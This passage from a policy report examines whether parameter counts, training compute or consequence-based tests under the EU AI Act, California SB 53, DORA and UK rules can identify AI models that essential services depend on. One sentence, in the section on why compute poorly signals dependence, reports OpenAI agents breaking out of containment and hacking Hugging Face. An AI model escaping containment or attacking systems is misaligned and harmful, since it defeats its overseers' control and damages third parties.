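| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |

A threshold of 100 billion parameters would cover all four models if it applied to total parameters but none of them if it applied to active parameters. The choice can also change which model ranks as larger. Kimi K2 has about 55% more total parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but fewer active ones.

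A legislature would therefore have to say which count it meant. The total is easier to check and indicates how much memory a model needs, since the computer has to store the idle experts too. The active count better indicates how much computation each token requires, but it can vary within a model. In LongCat-2.0, another model in the survey, it ranges from 33 billion to 56 billion.

### Similar ability in fewer parameters

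Developers can shrink a model in several ways without losing much of its ability. In distillation, they run a large "teacher" model on many examples and train a smaller "student" to reproduce its answers. The student can learn much of what the teacher does on those tasks with far fewer parameters. In pruning, developers remove the parameters that contribute least.

A third method, quantisation, stores each parameter less precisely. Cutting the storage per parameter from 16 bits to 4 would shrink a 70-billion-parameter model from 140 gigabytes to 35, small enough for a single 80-gigabyte chip. The parameter count would not change, so it would no longer be a reliable guide to the hardware the model needs.

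Better training data and design can also reduce the number of parameters a model needs. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model of that name uses at most 16 billion active parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from earlier that year, uses 49 billion. The two performed about equally well overall when DeepSeek tested them before their final stages of training. The newer model had learned from more diverse data, which included more than text. It also needs much less memory to store intermediate results for text it has already processed.

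Any fixed threshold for size would therefore become outdated. It would keep covering old, large models while missing newer, smaller ones that could do the same work. A provider could also design its next model to fall just below the threshold.

The more serious problem for infrastructure law is that shrinking a model does not make anyone less dependent on it. Suppose a group of banks checks payments with a 200-billion-parameter model, and the provider replaces it with a distilled version a tenth of the size. If the threshold were 100 billion parameters, the law would stop covering the model after the switch, even though a failure would disrupt just as many payments.

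### Secret counts

Companies that keep their models' parameters private almost always keep the number of parameters secret too, according to Nikolić. Outsiders can try to estimate it with Nikolić's method, which gives a model fragments of famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and measures how often it predicts the next word correctly, because larger models tend to have memorised more. Nikolić calibrated the method on 19 dense models of known size and then tested it on 16 mixture-of-experts models, where its estimates never exceeded the true total.

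The method gives only a minimum size, however, so it might show that a model was above a threshold but never that it was below one. It also assumes that the provider is not trying to disguise the model's size.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's size from its factual knowledge. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V3 was within 5% of the true figure, but its estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more than five times too high. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, the estimate was 2.2 trillion with reasoning mode on and 181 billion with it off. An authority could hardly impose duties based on estimates this unreliable.

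A regulator could require providers to disclose how many parameters a model has. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) explain in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* that the AI Act already makes providers document this number. The EU's documentation form, which the compliance company Dastra has reproduced, has a field for the total to at least two significant figures. Some providers of open-source models are exempt from this duty, but only if they publish the parameters, which anyone can then count.

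Secrecy about model size is therefore a bigger problem for operators than for regulators. A hospital could not tell whether a size threshold covered its supplier's model unless the supplier or the authority told it.

### Size and dependence

Even an accurate, up-to-date measure of a model's size would not show how many essential services rely on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) criticises training compute as a measure of risk because it does not reflect how models are "distributed and adopted in the economy", and the same criticism applies to size.

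Operators may favor small models because they are cheaper and faster, and because a utility or hospital can run one on its own machines without sending sensitive data to an outside company. But there appears to be no public count of the models that hospitals, banks and utilities use, so it would be unwise to assume that either small or large models dominate essential services.

The American transparency bill treats the number of users as a separate measure. It would cover a company whose model had more than 10 million monthly users, including people who reach the model through another company's product. This comes closer to measuring dependence, but it still counts someone asking for a recipe the same as a dispatcher sending an ambulance.

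Company size, which NIS2 measures by staff and finances, is also distinct from model size. A firm with 30 employees can build a service on a downloaded trillion-parameter model, and one of the world's largest companies can offer a model small enough to run on a phone. A figure set for companies should not be used as a threshold for models, or the reverse, without a separate reason.

The California report points out that even a model's developer may not know who depends on it, especially if the developer has published the model for anyone to use. The developer can count downloads, but a single download might serve one student or, through a software supplier, fifty hospitals.

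## Can training compute show that a model is critical?

Most laws aimed at the most capable AI models use training compute to decide which models they cover. Legislators chose this measure to identify models that might be dangerous, whereas a regulator of critical infrastructure would need to identify models that hospitals and utilities depend on.

### The thresholds in force

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The law then classes it as a model with systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce that risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue at that time that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having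 systemic risk.

California's Senate Bill 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer cannot rebut that classification by showing that the model is harmless. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that also pass a revenue threshold.

New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier laws too, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records. When New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. Illinois's SB 315 has a similar structure, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks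 by the Washington think tank CSIS. *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high compute thresholds common in American bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the training compute threshold to a decree. The decree sets it at 10^26 operations and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how serious its risks are.

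The European threshold is easier to change than California's. The Commission can amend it through secondary legislation to keep up with better algorithms or more efficient hardware. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### How to count the operations

Documents on this subject often abbreviate "floating-point operations" to FLOP. FLOPS usually means operations per second, a measure of a chip's speed. The legal thresholds are for total operations, so a slow computer can reach them if it runs for long enough.

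The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept two ways of estimating the total. The first starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × seconds of training × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved

For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 60 days, would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the European threshold. Reaching 10^26 in the same time would take about 50,000 such chips.

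The second method estimates compute from the model's design. For most language models, the estimate is six operations per parameter per training token, counting only the active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model. A model with 49 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would need about 34 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations. A developer could therefore train a model with 1.6 trillion total parameters on fewer tokens and stay below the threshold.

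The guidelines allow an error of up to 30%. This is reasonable for a total of this size, but it means that if a provider estimates 9 × 10^24 operations, the true figure could be above or below the threshold.

A regulator also has to decide which computing counts. The EU Act's preamble includes all computing intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), fine-tuning (later training that shapes the model for use), and the generation of synthetic data (training examples that another model writes).

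Synthetic data can make up much of the total for a small model. Suppose a teacher model with 50 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens of examples for a student with 10 billion parameters:

- Writing the examples takes 2 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^12 operations, or 10^23.
- Training the student on them takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 operations, or 6 × 10^22.

A count that ignored synthetic data would miss more than 60% of the compute. The full total is still only about a sixtieth of the European threshold. Neither figure includes training the teacher model, which might have taken a hundred times as much compute.

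California's law counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. Its definition does not mention synthetic data, so a developer could calculate different totals for the same model under California and EU rules.

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25. If the company does not know how much compute trained the original, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

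This is a sensible way to decide who should answer for a model's general abilities, but it would work badly for infrastructure. A software supplier might use 10^22 operations to adapt that model for emergency dispatch, a thousandth of the amount that would make the supplier a provider. If the adaptation caused the model to misclassify the urgency of calls, people could still die.

### How many models pass

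Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. The list runs to about mid-2025, so the number must be higher now. Only two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI labels the Opus 4 estimate speculative and thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so Opus 4 might not pass the American threshold.

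The list is uncertain at the lower threshold too. Epoch AI believes 22 further models are below 10^25 but cannot confidently rule out that they are above it. It rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. For many of the others, it estimated training compute from the model's scores on standard tests, by comparing them with the scores of models whose compute is known.

When Epoch AI used test scores to estimate the training compute of models whose true compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25. An authority relying on that estimate would have presumed that the model carried systemic risk, although its training compute was below the threshold.

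Regulators can demand training records, but outsiders usually can't check the result. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the most capable systems are the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold parameter counts, dataset sizes and training code.

The number of covered models will grow if the thresholds don't change. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Requiring a risk assessment from each provider would be manageable with that many models, but the list would be long for an agency that had to prepare for the loss of each one.

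### The case for compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, is the fullest defence of these thresholds. It argues on practical grounds that training compute is the best available measure for identifying models that deserve a closer look.

More compute generally produces a more capable model, and more capable models can do more harm. Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capability, citing its link with performance on standard tests. A developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, because it has to reserve and pay for the chips. A regulator can therefore act before the model reaches anyone, without waiting to test it for dangerous abilities or count its users.

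Compute is also hard to hide. A training run near the thresholds needs thousands of specialised chips, a data centre and a large supply of electricity, all of which leave records with other companies. Checking those records costs far less than thoroughly evaluating the model. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small firms without a special exemption.

Heim and Koessler propose a scheme in which exceeding the compute threshold triggers notification and further assessment, and the assessment determines what safeguards the developer needs. They do not claim that compute measures risk precisely. Some models above the threshold will turn out to be harmless, and some effort will be wasted on them.

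A compute threshold used as a filter can flag some models unnecessarily, but it has to catch nearly every model that matters, because officials never examine the models below it. In 2024 it was plausible that a threshold could do this for dangerous abilities, since models trained with little compute were usually weak and weak models could not do much harm.

### Hooker's critique and the later evidence

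Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argued that the relationship between training compute and ability was uncertain and changing fast. Smaller, newer models were already outperforming much larger, older ones. Developers could improve a model through better data, distillation, or techniques applied after training, without adding much to its total compute. A threshold written into law therefore depended on a forecast of this relationship that nobody knew how to make. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using compute alongside other measures of risk.

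Later estimates of efficiency support much of this. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed the results of many tests on one scale so that they could compare models from different years. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, the time for a tenfold reduction is:

log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months

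If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in early 2028. The EU's AI Act, published almost two and a half years ago in July 2024, set its threshold at 10^25. If the sixfold rate has held since then, an ability that required 10^25 operations at the time would now require about 1.4 × 10^23, which is barely above the level at which the Commission starts to consider a model general-purpose.

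The calculation is rough because the rate is uncertain and may depend on the scale of training. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which the mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations but by a factor of 4 in one of 10^25. If real improvements behave like this, a rate measured on the largest runs would overstate how quickly the same ability becomes available in smaller ones, and the tenfold reduction would take longer than 15 months. Even at a threefold annual gain, it would take about 25 months, which is still quick by the standards of legislation.

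A fixed compute threshold therefore goes out of date, much as a fixed threshold for size does. Raising the compute threshold would shorten the list of covered models but miss more of the efficiently trained ones, and lowering it would do the opposite.

The most direct recent evidence comes from Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, and that some of those models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. This casts further doubt on Epoch AI's listing of Claude Opus 4 above 10^26, although Anthropic released that model in 2025.

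The legal total could be much larger if Anthropic's figure covered only pre-training. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a later clarification on Twitter. This is close to California's method of counting. The reported clarification doesn't mention synthetic data, so a total calculated for the EU could be higher.

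Another forum user, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions and that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. The user also raised a problem with counting operations. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, and the user says that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers gives a 4.4-times speedup on Nvidia's newest design. An operation counts the same towards a legal threshold at either precision, so equal totals can represent quite different amounts of hardware and money.

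Anthropic's disclosure has limited consequences in Europe, because a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is still far above the EU's threshold. It matters more in California, where the law requires a published report on each new frontier model. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would not need a report, however capable it was. The company could still have duties as a frontier developer if it had trained any model above that threshold.

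### Compute spent after training

Training compute also excludes the computation a model does when someone uses it. A "reasoning" model can use more operations on a hard problem by producing long chains of intermediate steps, and an AI agent can keep trying different approaches. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that when researchers raised the limit on how much compute agents could use during tests, the agents' measured capability changed, as did the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. The institute had already published results in March 2026 suggesting that tests with modest compute limits understate what models can do in cyber tasks.

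The same model can be more or less dangerous depending on how much its user spends on running it, even though its training compute stays the same. Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of reasoning models from their test scores because extra computation during use could have produced those scores.

Some people in the industry are now looking for a better measure than training compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare models by how well they predict text after pre-training, measured as loss or perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who considers this much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains account for a large part of recent progress. Kaplan replied that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage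 in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Both sides are trying to measure ability, and a regulator can't learn from a measure of ability which models a water company uses.

### ESM3 and the edge of the definition

Compute matters under these laws only if they cover that type of model, and the protein model ESM3 has become a test case. ESM3, from EvolutionaryScale, works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins. Given part of this information about a protein, it fills in the rest. It can help scientists design new proteins for medicine, but some researchers fear it could help others design weapons.

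Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the EU's rules for the riskiest models should cover ESM3 but currently do not. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective and cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

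The legal dispute is about whether ESM3 counts as a general-purpose model. Even its smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, passes the billion-parameter mark in the preamble to the AI Act. But ESM3 produces proteins, so it appears not to meet the language condition in the Commission's guidelines. The Commission reasons that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason across many subjects. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations, but only if the model is already general-purpose.

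Qureshi and colleagues say that the smallest ESM3 model took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, about ten times the Commission's threshold of 10^23 for general-purpose models. That figure is hard to reconcile with their other numbers. Training a model of its size, 1.4 billion parameters, once on 771 billion tokens would take about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, so reaching the stated total would require about 165 passes through the data. The version with 98 billion parameters would need only two or three passes, so the figure almost certainly belongs to that one. The smallest version, which anyone can download and which worries Qureshi and colleagues most, may therefore fail to meet the compute threshold as well as the language condition.

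The mix-up suggests that a compute threshold can be unclear in practice. One model name can cover several versions whose training compute differs by a factor of more than 100, and a law has to apply to a particular version.

### Why compute is a poor sign of dependence

All of the evidence so far concerns whether compute can identify capable or dangerous models. Regulators applying infrastructure law need to know who would be harmed if a model stopped working or went wrong, and the amount of compute used to train it provides very little information about that.

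A model's training compute is fixed before the first operator signs a contract. If one hospital adopts the model this year and two hundred adopt it next year, the country's exposure grows enormously but the training compute stays the same. Frontier regulators like compute because they can know it before release, but that is a weakness here, since dependence develops after release.

Some models on Epoch AI's list show how a threshold of 10^25 operations could be too broad. Meta was still training Llama 4 Behemoth when Epoch added it at 5.2 × 10^25, so nobody outside the company could have depended on it. The list also includes the video generators Sora and Veo 2. Losing either might seriously inconvenience an advertising agency, but it is hard to see how it would threaten a country's water or electricity.

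A compute threshold can also miss a critical model, which is the more worrying error. DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train by the usual formula, a third of the European threshold of 10^25. Many Chinese hospitals installed DeepSeek's models in early 2025. That doesn't show how much the hospitals came to rely on them, but a regulator who looked only at models above the threshold would never have checked.

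Efficiency gains could widen this gap. When a given ability becomes cheaper to produce, more organisations can afford to build it into their work, and some can run the model on their own machines. Dependence on a type of model may therefore spread as the compute needed to train it falls. A law with a fixed compute threshold would fail to cover such models at about the time they came into common use.

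The compute a model uses in operation rises with use, but it doesn't show whether that use is essential. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters helps dispatchers with 100,000 emergency calls a day and processes 2,000 tokens for each call. At two operations per parameter per token, the service would use about 10^22 operations a year. An office that generated marketing videos could easily use more. The dispatch service would take more than 600 years to match the 6.3 × 10^24 operations that trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens.

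The duties attached to compute thresholds also fit infrastructure poorly. CSIS finds that all current American frontier bills define catastrophic risk by high figures, typically 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. California does not include a model simply going offline among the incidents that developers must report. Even a serious security breach can fall outside the reporting requirement. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that when OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold.

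### What would have to be true

Compute and dependence might still be related. Training a model with 10^26 operations is expensive, and a company that spends the money usually hopes to recover it from a large number of customers. Companies also train small models for longer when they expect heavy use. This raises compute but not the parameter count, so compute should be a somewhat better guide to expected use than size is.

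A further argument is that the models with the most training compute would be the hardest to replace. Only a few providers can supply a model for tasks that need the very best, so an operator that loses its provider has few alternatives. Dozens of models might be adequate for tasks that need only modest ability.

A compute threshold would work as a first filter for infrastructure only if nearly all the models that essential operators rely on were above it, and if operators could quickly replace any model below it, including one connected to their own records and equipment. Both conditions would have to hold even as efficiency rose sixfold each year, or an authority would have to keep adjusting the threshold.

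The second condition looks doubtful even now. Even if a hospital finds another model of equal ability, it has to test the new one, connect it to its systems and retrain its staff, which can take just as long for a small model as for a large one. A modest model that a supplier has adapted to one utility's pumps might be harder to replace than the country's most advanced chatbot.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the first condition, though a government could run one. It would ask hospitals, banks, utilities and emergency services which models they use and what would happen if each one failed, then compare the answers with the models' training compute. Suppose the survey found 20 models whose loss would cause serious disruption. If 19 of them were above 10^25, officials might accept the threshold as a filter and cover the exception separately. If eight were below it, the threshold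 would miss 40% of them.

A government that had surveyed which models its essential services depend on would have little need to infer this from training compute. A compute threshold would be most useful for models too new to appear in the survey. The government could require providers to tell the infrastructure agency before releasing a model above the threshold, and the agency could then ask operators whether they planned to adopt it.

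## How do existing laws measure the consequences of disruption?

A government could survey operators to learn which models they depend on, but a law would still have to specify how much dependence makes a model critical infrastructure. Legislators have already set such thresholds for power stations, waterworks and the companies that supply banks with computing. Some laws use only a general word such as "catastrophic" and let officials decide what qualifies. The most exact test, in EU financial law, consists largely of percentages that officials calculate from registers of contracts. Legislators did not write these laws for general-purpose AI models, but several could already cover the companies that provide them.

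### The American lists

The loosest test is in section 9 of Executive Order 13636, the White House's *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013). It directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to list infrastructure where a cybersecurity incident could reasonably have "catastrophic regional or national effects" on public health or safety, economic security or national security.

The order requires "consistent, objective criteria" for this list but does not supply any. It sets no threshold for deaths, financial loss or the number of people affected. Officials review the list every year, notify each listed company in confidence and explain their reasons, and the company can ask them to reconsider. A company would have very little basis for predicting whether the test covers it.

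Section 9 bars the Secretary from listing "any commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services", and the order defines neither phrase. A public chatbot looks like a consumer service, and a model that any business can license looks like a commercial product. A hosted model that a utility reaches over the internet is harder to classify, because it is arguably a service rather than a product, and the utility is not a consumer. The provider would still have a decent argument for keeping the model off the list, however many utilities relied on it. The utilities themselves could still be listed.

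President Biden's 2024 memorandum on systemically important entities used broader wording. According to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, officials set priorities by the potential for "disruption or malfunction" to cause nationally significant and cascading harm. "Malfunction" could include corrupted answers. The harm need not start with a cyberattack, and the definition doesn't exclude information technology. But the law firm Freshfields notes that the new list also fulfils the section 9 duty, so a provider might argue that the old exclusion still applied.

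The status of this category has been unclear since President Trump put the memorandum under review, though a March 2026 Congressional Research Service report still covered the category. The list is secret under the memorandum, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes an AI provider or whether anyone is keeping it up to date.

### The British test for suppliers to finance

British law applies a similarly open test to a single industry. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as amended in 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier to financial firms as a "critical third party" only if it believes that a failure in or disruption to the supplier's services "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system".

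The Treasury must consider how much the services matter to essential activities, and the number and type of financial firms that use them. The Act sets no minimum for either. It doesn't mention substitutability, meaning how quickly and fully users could move to another provider or way of working, but the Treasury can still consider it.

This test is easier to apply than "catastrophic" because it specifies what must be at risk. It could also cover a corrupted model. If a model mispriced risks at dozens of insurers for a year, customers might lose confidence in those insurers even though the service never went down, and a lawyer could plausibly call the mispricing a "failure in" the service.

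The British criteria are too vague for a supplier to calculate its own status, but the procedure gives it warning and a chance to object. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) sets out the usual steps. The financial regulators recommend a company, and the Treasury writes to it and normally gives it three months to respond. The Treasury then expects to decide within another three months, and it publishes every designation as a regulation.

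The Treasury designates a company as a whole, then tells it which of its services count as material. The regulators oversee only those services, so designating a company that sells office software as well as core computing for banks would not bring the office software under supervision.

### Six factors in the EU, and Germany's 500,000 people

The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 applies to eleven sectors, including energy, transport, health, drinking water and food. It deals with threats other than cyberattacks, such as floods and sabotage, and leaves cybersecurity to NIS2. Each member state had until July 2026 to identify its critical entities. To qualify, an organisation must provide an essential service and have infrastructure in the country, and an incident there must be capable of causing "significant disruptive effects". Article 7 lists six factors for judging whether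 the effects would be significant:

1. The number of users who rely on the service.
2. The extent to which other sectors depend on it.
3. The severity and duration of the possible effects on the economy and society, the environment, public safety or health.
4. The organisation's share of the market.
5. The geographic area that could suffer, including areas across a border, and how isolated it is.
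6. The organisation's importance in keeping the service at a sufficient level, given the available alternatives.

A regulator who had good answers on all six factors would also know most of what matters about an AI provider. The second factor would show whether hospitals, banks and power companies all used the same model, and the sixth would show whether operators could replace it in a day or would need a year.

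The directive doesn't say how to weigh the factors, however. Suppose one provider has a large market share and many rivals that could take over its customers, while another has a small share but no rivals that could do so. Two member states could reasonably disagree about which was critical. Member states may set thresholds for the factors, but must report those thresholds to the Commission.

The directive would currently have little effect on AI providers. It has no category for them, and a cloud company that hosts models would belong to the digital infrastructure sector, which the directive exempts from most of its duties.

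Germany has long attached a number to its own definition of critical infrastructure. The usual line in its regulation is 500,000 people served by a facility. For each kind of facility, the regulation turns that line into something the operator can measure. For drinking water, it assumes that each person uses 44 cubic metres a year:

500,000 people × 44 cubic metres = 22 million cubic metres a year

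A waterworks can tell whether the law covers it by comparing its meter readings with that figure. For hospitals, the threshold is 30,000 inpatient cases a year.

A fixed threshold is clear, but it can exclude facilities that have no substitute. A waterworks that supplies 490,000 people falls just below the usual threshold, even if it is the only source of water in a remote valley. The fifth and sixth factors in the directive would cover this case.

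The German method would be hard to apply to AI because it needs a unit that means roughly the same thing everywhere. A cubic metre of drinking water does much the same for one household as for another, which is not true of a thousand tokens from a model. A regulator could instead count the people the model's customers serve. If a city of 600,000 relied on a model to sort its emergency calls, the regulator would count all 600,000 residents, although only a few would call on a given day. The law would also have to specify how heavily the dispatch service must rely on the model before the city's residents count.

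### The EU's test for technology suppliers to finance

The most exact of these tests is in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. DORA lets the three European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate financial supervision across the EU, designate a technology supplier as critical and oversee it directly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets out how they choose these suppliers.

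*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) argues that an AI system supporting a financial service counts as information and communication technology (ICT), so all of DORA's ICT rules apply to it. That reading fits a hosted model well but a downloaded one less well, because DORA defines ICT services as ones that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis.

The authorities begin with tests that are mostly numerical. A provider has to pass every one of them:

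- **Share of firms.** It serves at least 10% of the firms in some category, such as insurers.
- **Share of assets.** The firms it serves in that category hold at least 10% of the category's assets.
- **Systemic banks.** Its customers include one global systemically important institution, or three banks that matter greatly to a single country or the EU, or one such bank with an official importance score above 3,000.
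- **Other systemic firms.** Its customers include at least one systemic trading venue, clearing house, securities depository or trade repository, or three systemic firms of other kinds.
- **Difficulty of replacement.** At least 10% of the firms in a category have no alternative provider with enough capacity, or at least 10% would find it "highly difficult" to move.

The last test offers two ways to pass, and a provider needs only one.

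All of these tests count only services that support a firm's critical or important functions. DORA defines these broadly as functions whose disruption would materially harm the firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with the law. A model would probably count if an insurer used it to settle claims, but not if the insurer used it to write advertisements.

The authorities then assess the remaining providers without fixed numerical thresholds. They consider how many firms would suffer if the service stopped, how badly, and how far the systemic firms among them depend on one another. They also consider whether the service is critical to the firms' activities, whether the provider relies on the same subcontractors as others, and whether real alternatives exist. The Commission explains that the numerical tests come first because there are too many suppliers to study each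 in depth. An AI law could use the same two steps. A provider that the authorities judge critical can send them a reasoned objection before they make a final decision.

### An AI provider goes through the test

Suppose the EU has 1,000 insurers, and 130 of them use one company's model to decide claims. A global bank and a systemic trading venue also use the company's service for important functions.

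| Test | What DORA requires | The invented provider | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms | 10% of a category | 13% of insurers | Pass |
| Share of assets | 10% of the same category's assets | 22% of insurers' assets | Pass |
| Systemic banks | One global bank, or an equivalent | One global bank | Pass |
| Other systemic firms | One systemic trading venue, or an equivalent | One systemic trading venue | Pass |
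| No alternative provider | 10% of a category, or pass the next line | 4% of insurers | Below 10% |
| Very hard to move | 10% of a category, or pass the line above | 12% of insurers | Pass |

The provider passes the first step and moves to the second. If 9% of insurers would find it very hard to move away from it, instead of 12%, the provider fails and the authorities stop the assessment. A difference of 30 insurers therefore determines whether the assessment continues, although the model does the same work in both cases.

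The last test is stricter than it looks because the 10% refers to all insurers, including those that have never used the provider. Twelve per cent of 1,000 insurers is 120, so 120 of the provider's 130 customers, or 92%, would have to find moving very hard. At 9%, the figure is 90 customers. More than two-thirds of its customers would be stuck, and the provider would still fail. The share of a provider's customers who must be stuck depends on its reach:

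minimum share of customers = 10% ÷ share of firms served

This comes to 77% for a provider that serves 13% of insurers, but only 20% for one that serves half of them. The rule is reasonable if the aim is to protect the financial system, since 100 stranded insurers are a problem whether they are most of a provider's customers or a small share. But it doesn't help the customers of a smaller provider, who might be just as stuck.

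How firms use the model can also change the result. If 40 of the 130 insurers used it only for advertising, the count would fall to 90, or 9%, and the provider would no longer meet the first test.

The assets test measures the size of the customers, not how much they use the model. If an insurer has €100 billion in assets, all of it counts even if the model decides only travel claims, as long as that function is important enough. A provider with one huge customer and many small ones could therefore meet the assets threshold even if its model plays no part in handling most of those assets.

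The regulation could also miss a widely used general-purpose model, because its customers can be spread thinly across all kinds of firm, whereas specialised suppliers tend to concentrate in one. A provider that serves 9% of insurers, 9% of banks, 9% of payment companies and 9% of fund managers might have far more customers than the provider in the table, but it would fall below the threshold in every category. A test for AI might therefore also need to count customers across all categories combined.

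Corruption is harder to measure than loss. In Shelby's example, a bank's credit model slowly becomes less accurate as the bank attracts a new type of customer. The model still answers every application on time, so the bank's monitoring shows a healthy service while its decisions get worse. DORA's shares would still help a regulator see how many firms a shared fault could reach. But the second step covers the effect of "discontinuing" a service, and the substitutability test covers how hard it is to leave a provider. Neither measures how long a fault could spread before anyone noticed.

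A provider can work out only part of the result. It can count its customers and can often tell from their contracts which functions the service supports, because DORA requires extra terms for important functions. It is unlikely to know how hard its customers have said it would be to leave. Even the most exact consequence test in use is therefore less predictable for a provider than a compute threshold, which it can check against its own training records.

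### Who has been designated

On 18 November 2025 the European authorities published their first list of critical providers. It names 19 companies, according to the law firm TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data centre operators, telecommunications companies and financial technology specialists. None of them mainly develops general-purpose AI models, though Google and Microsoft offer such models to their cloud customers.

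ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the authorities reached their decisions but not how each provider scored, so outsiders can't tell whether an AI company came close to being designated. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) notes that some suppliers missing from the list arguably met the criteria, and that a technology outage occurred the day the list was published. DORA requires a new list every year, but the authorities do not appear to have published the 2026 list by early December.

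In January 2026, the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of the year, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*. The Treasury replied in April that it expected to make its first decisions by then.

Those decisions came in July. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* named Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK. The Treasury told the committee that these companies were the largest cloud providers to British finance, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026). The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the decision and said the government might at some point have to consider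 "designating specific AI firms".

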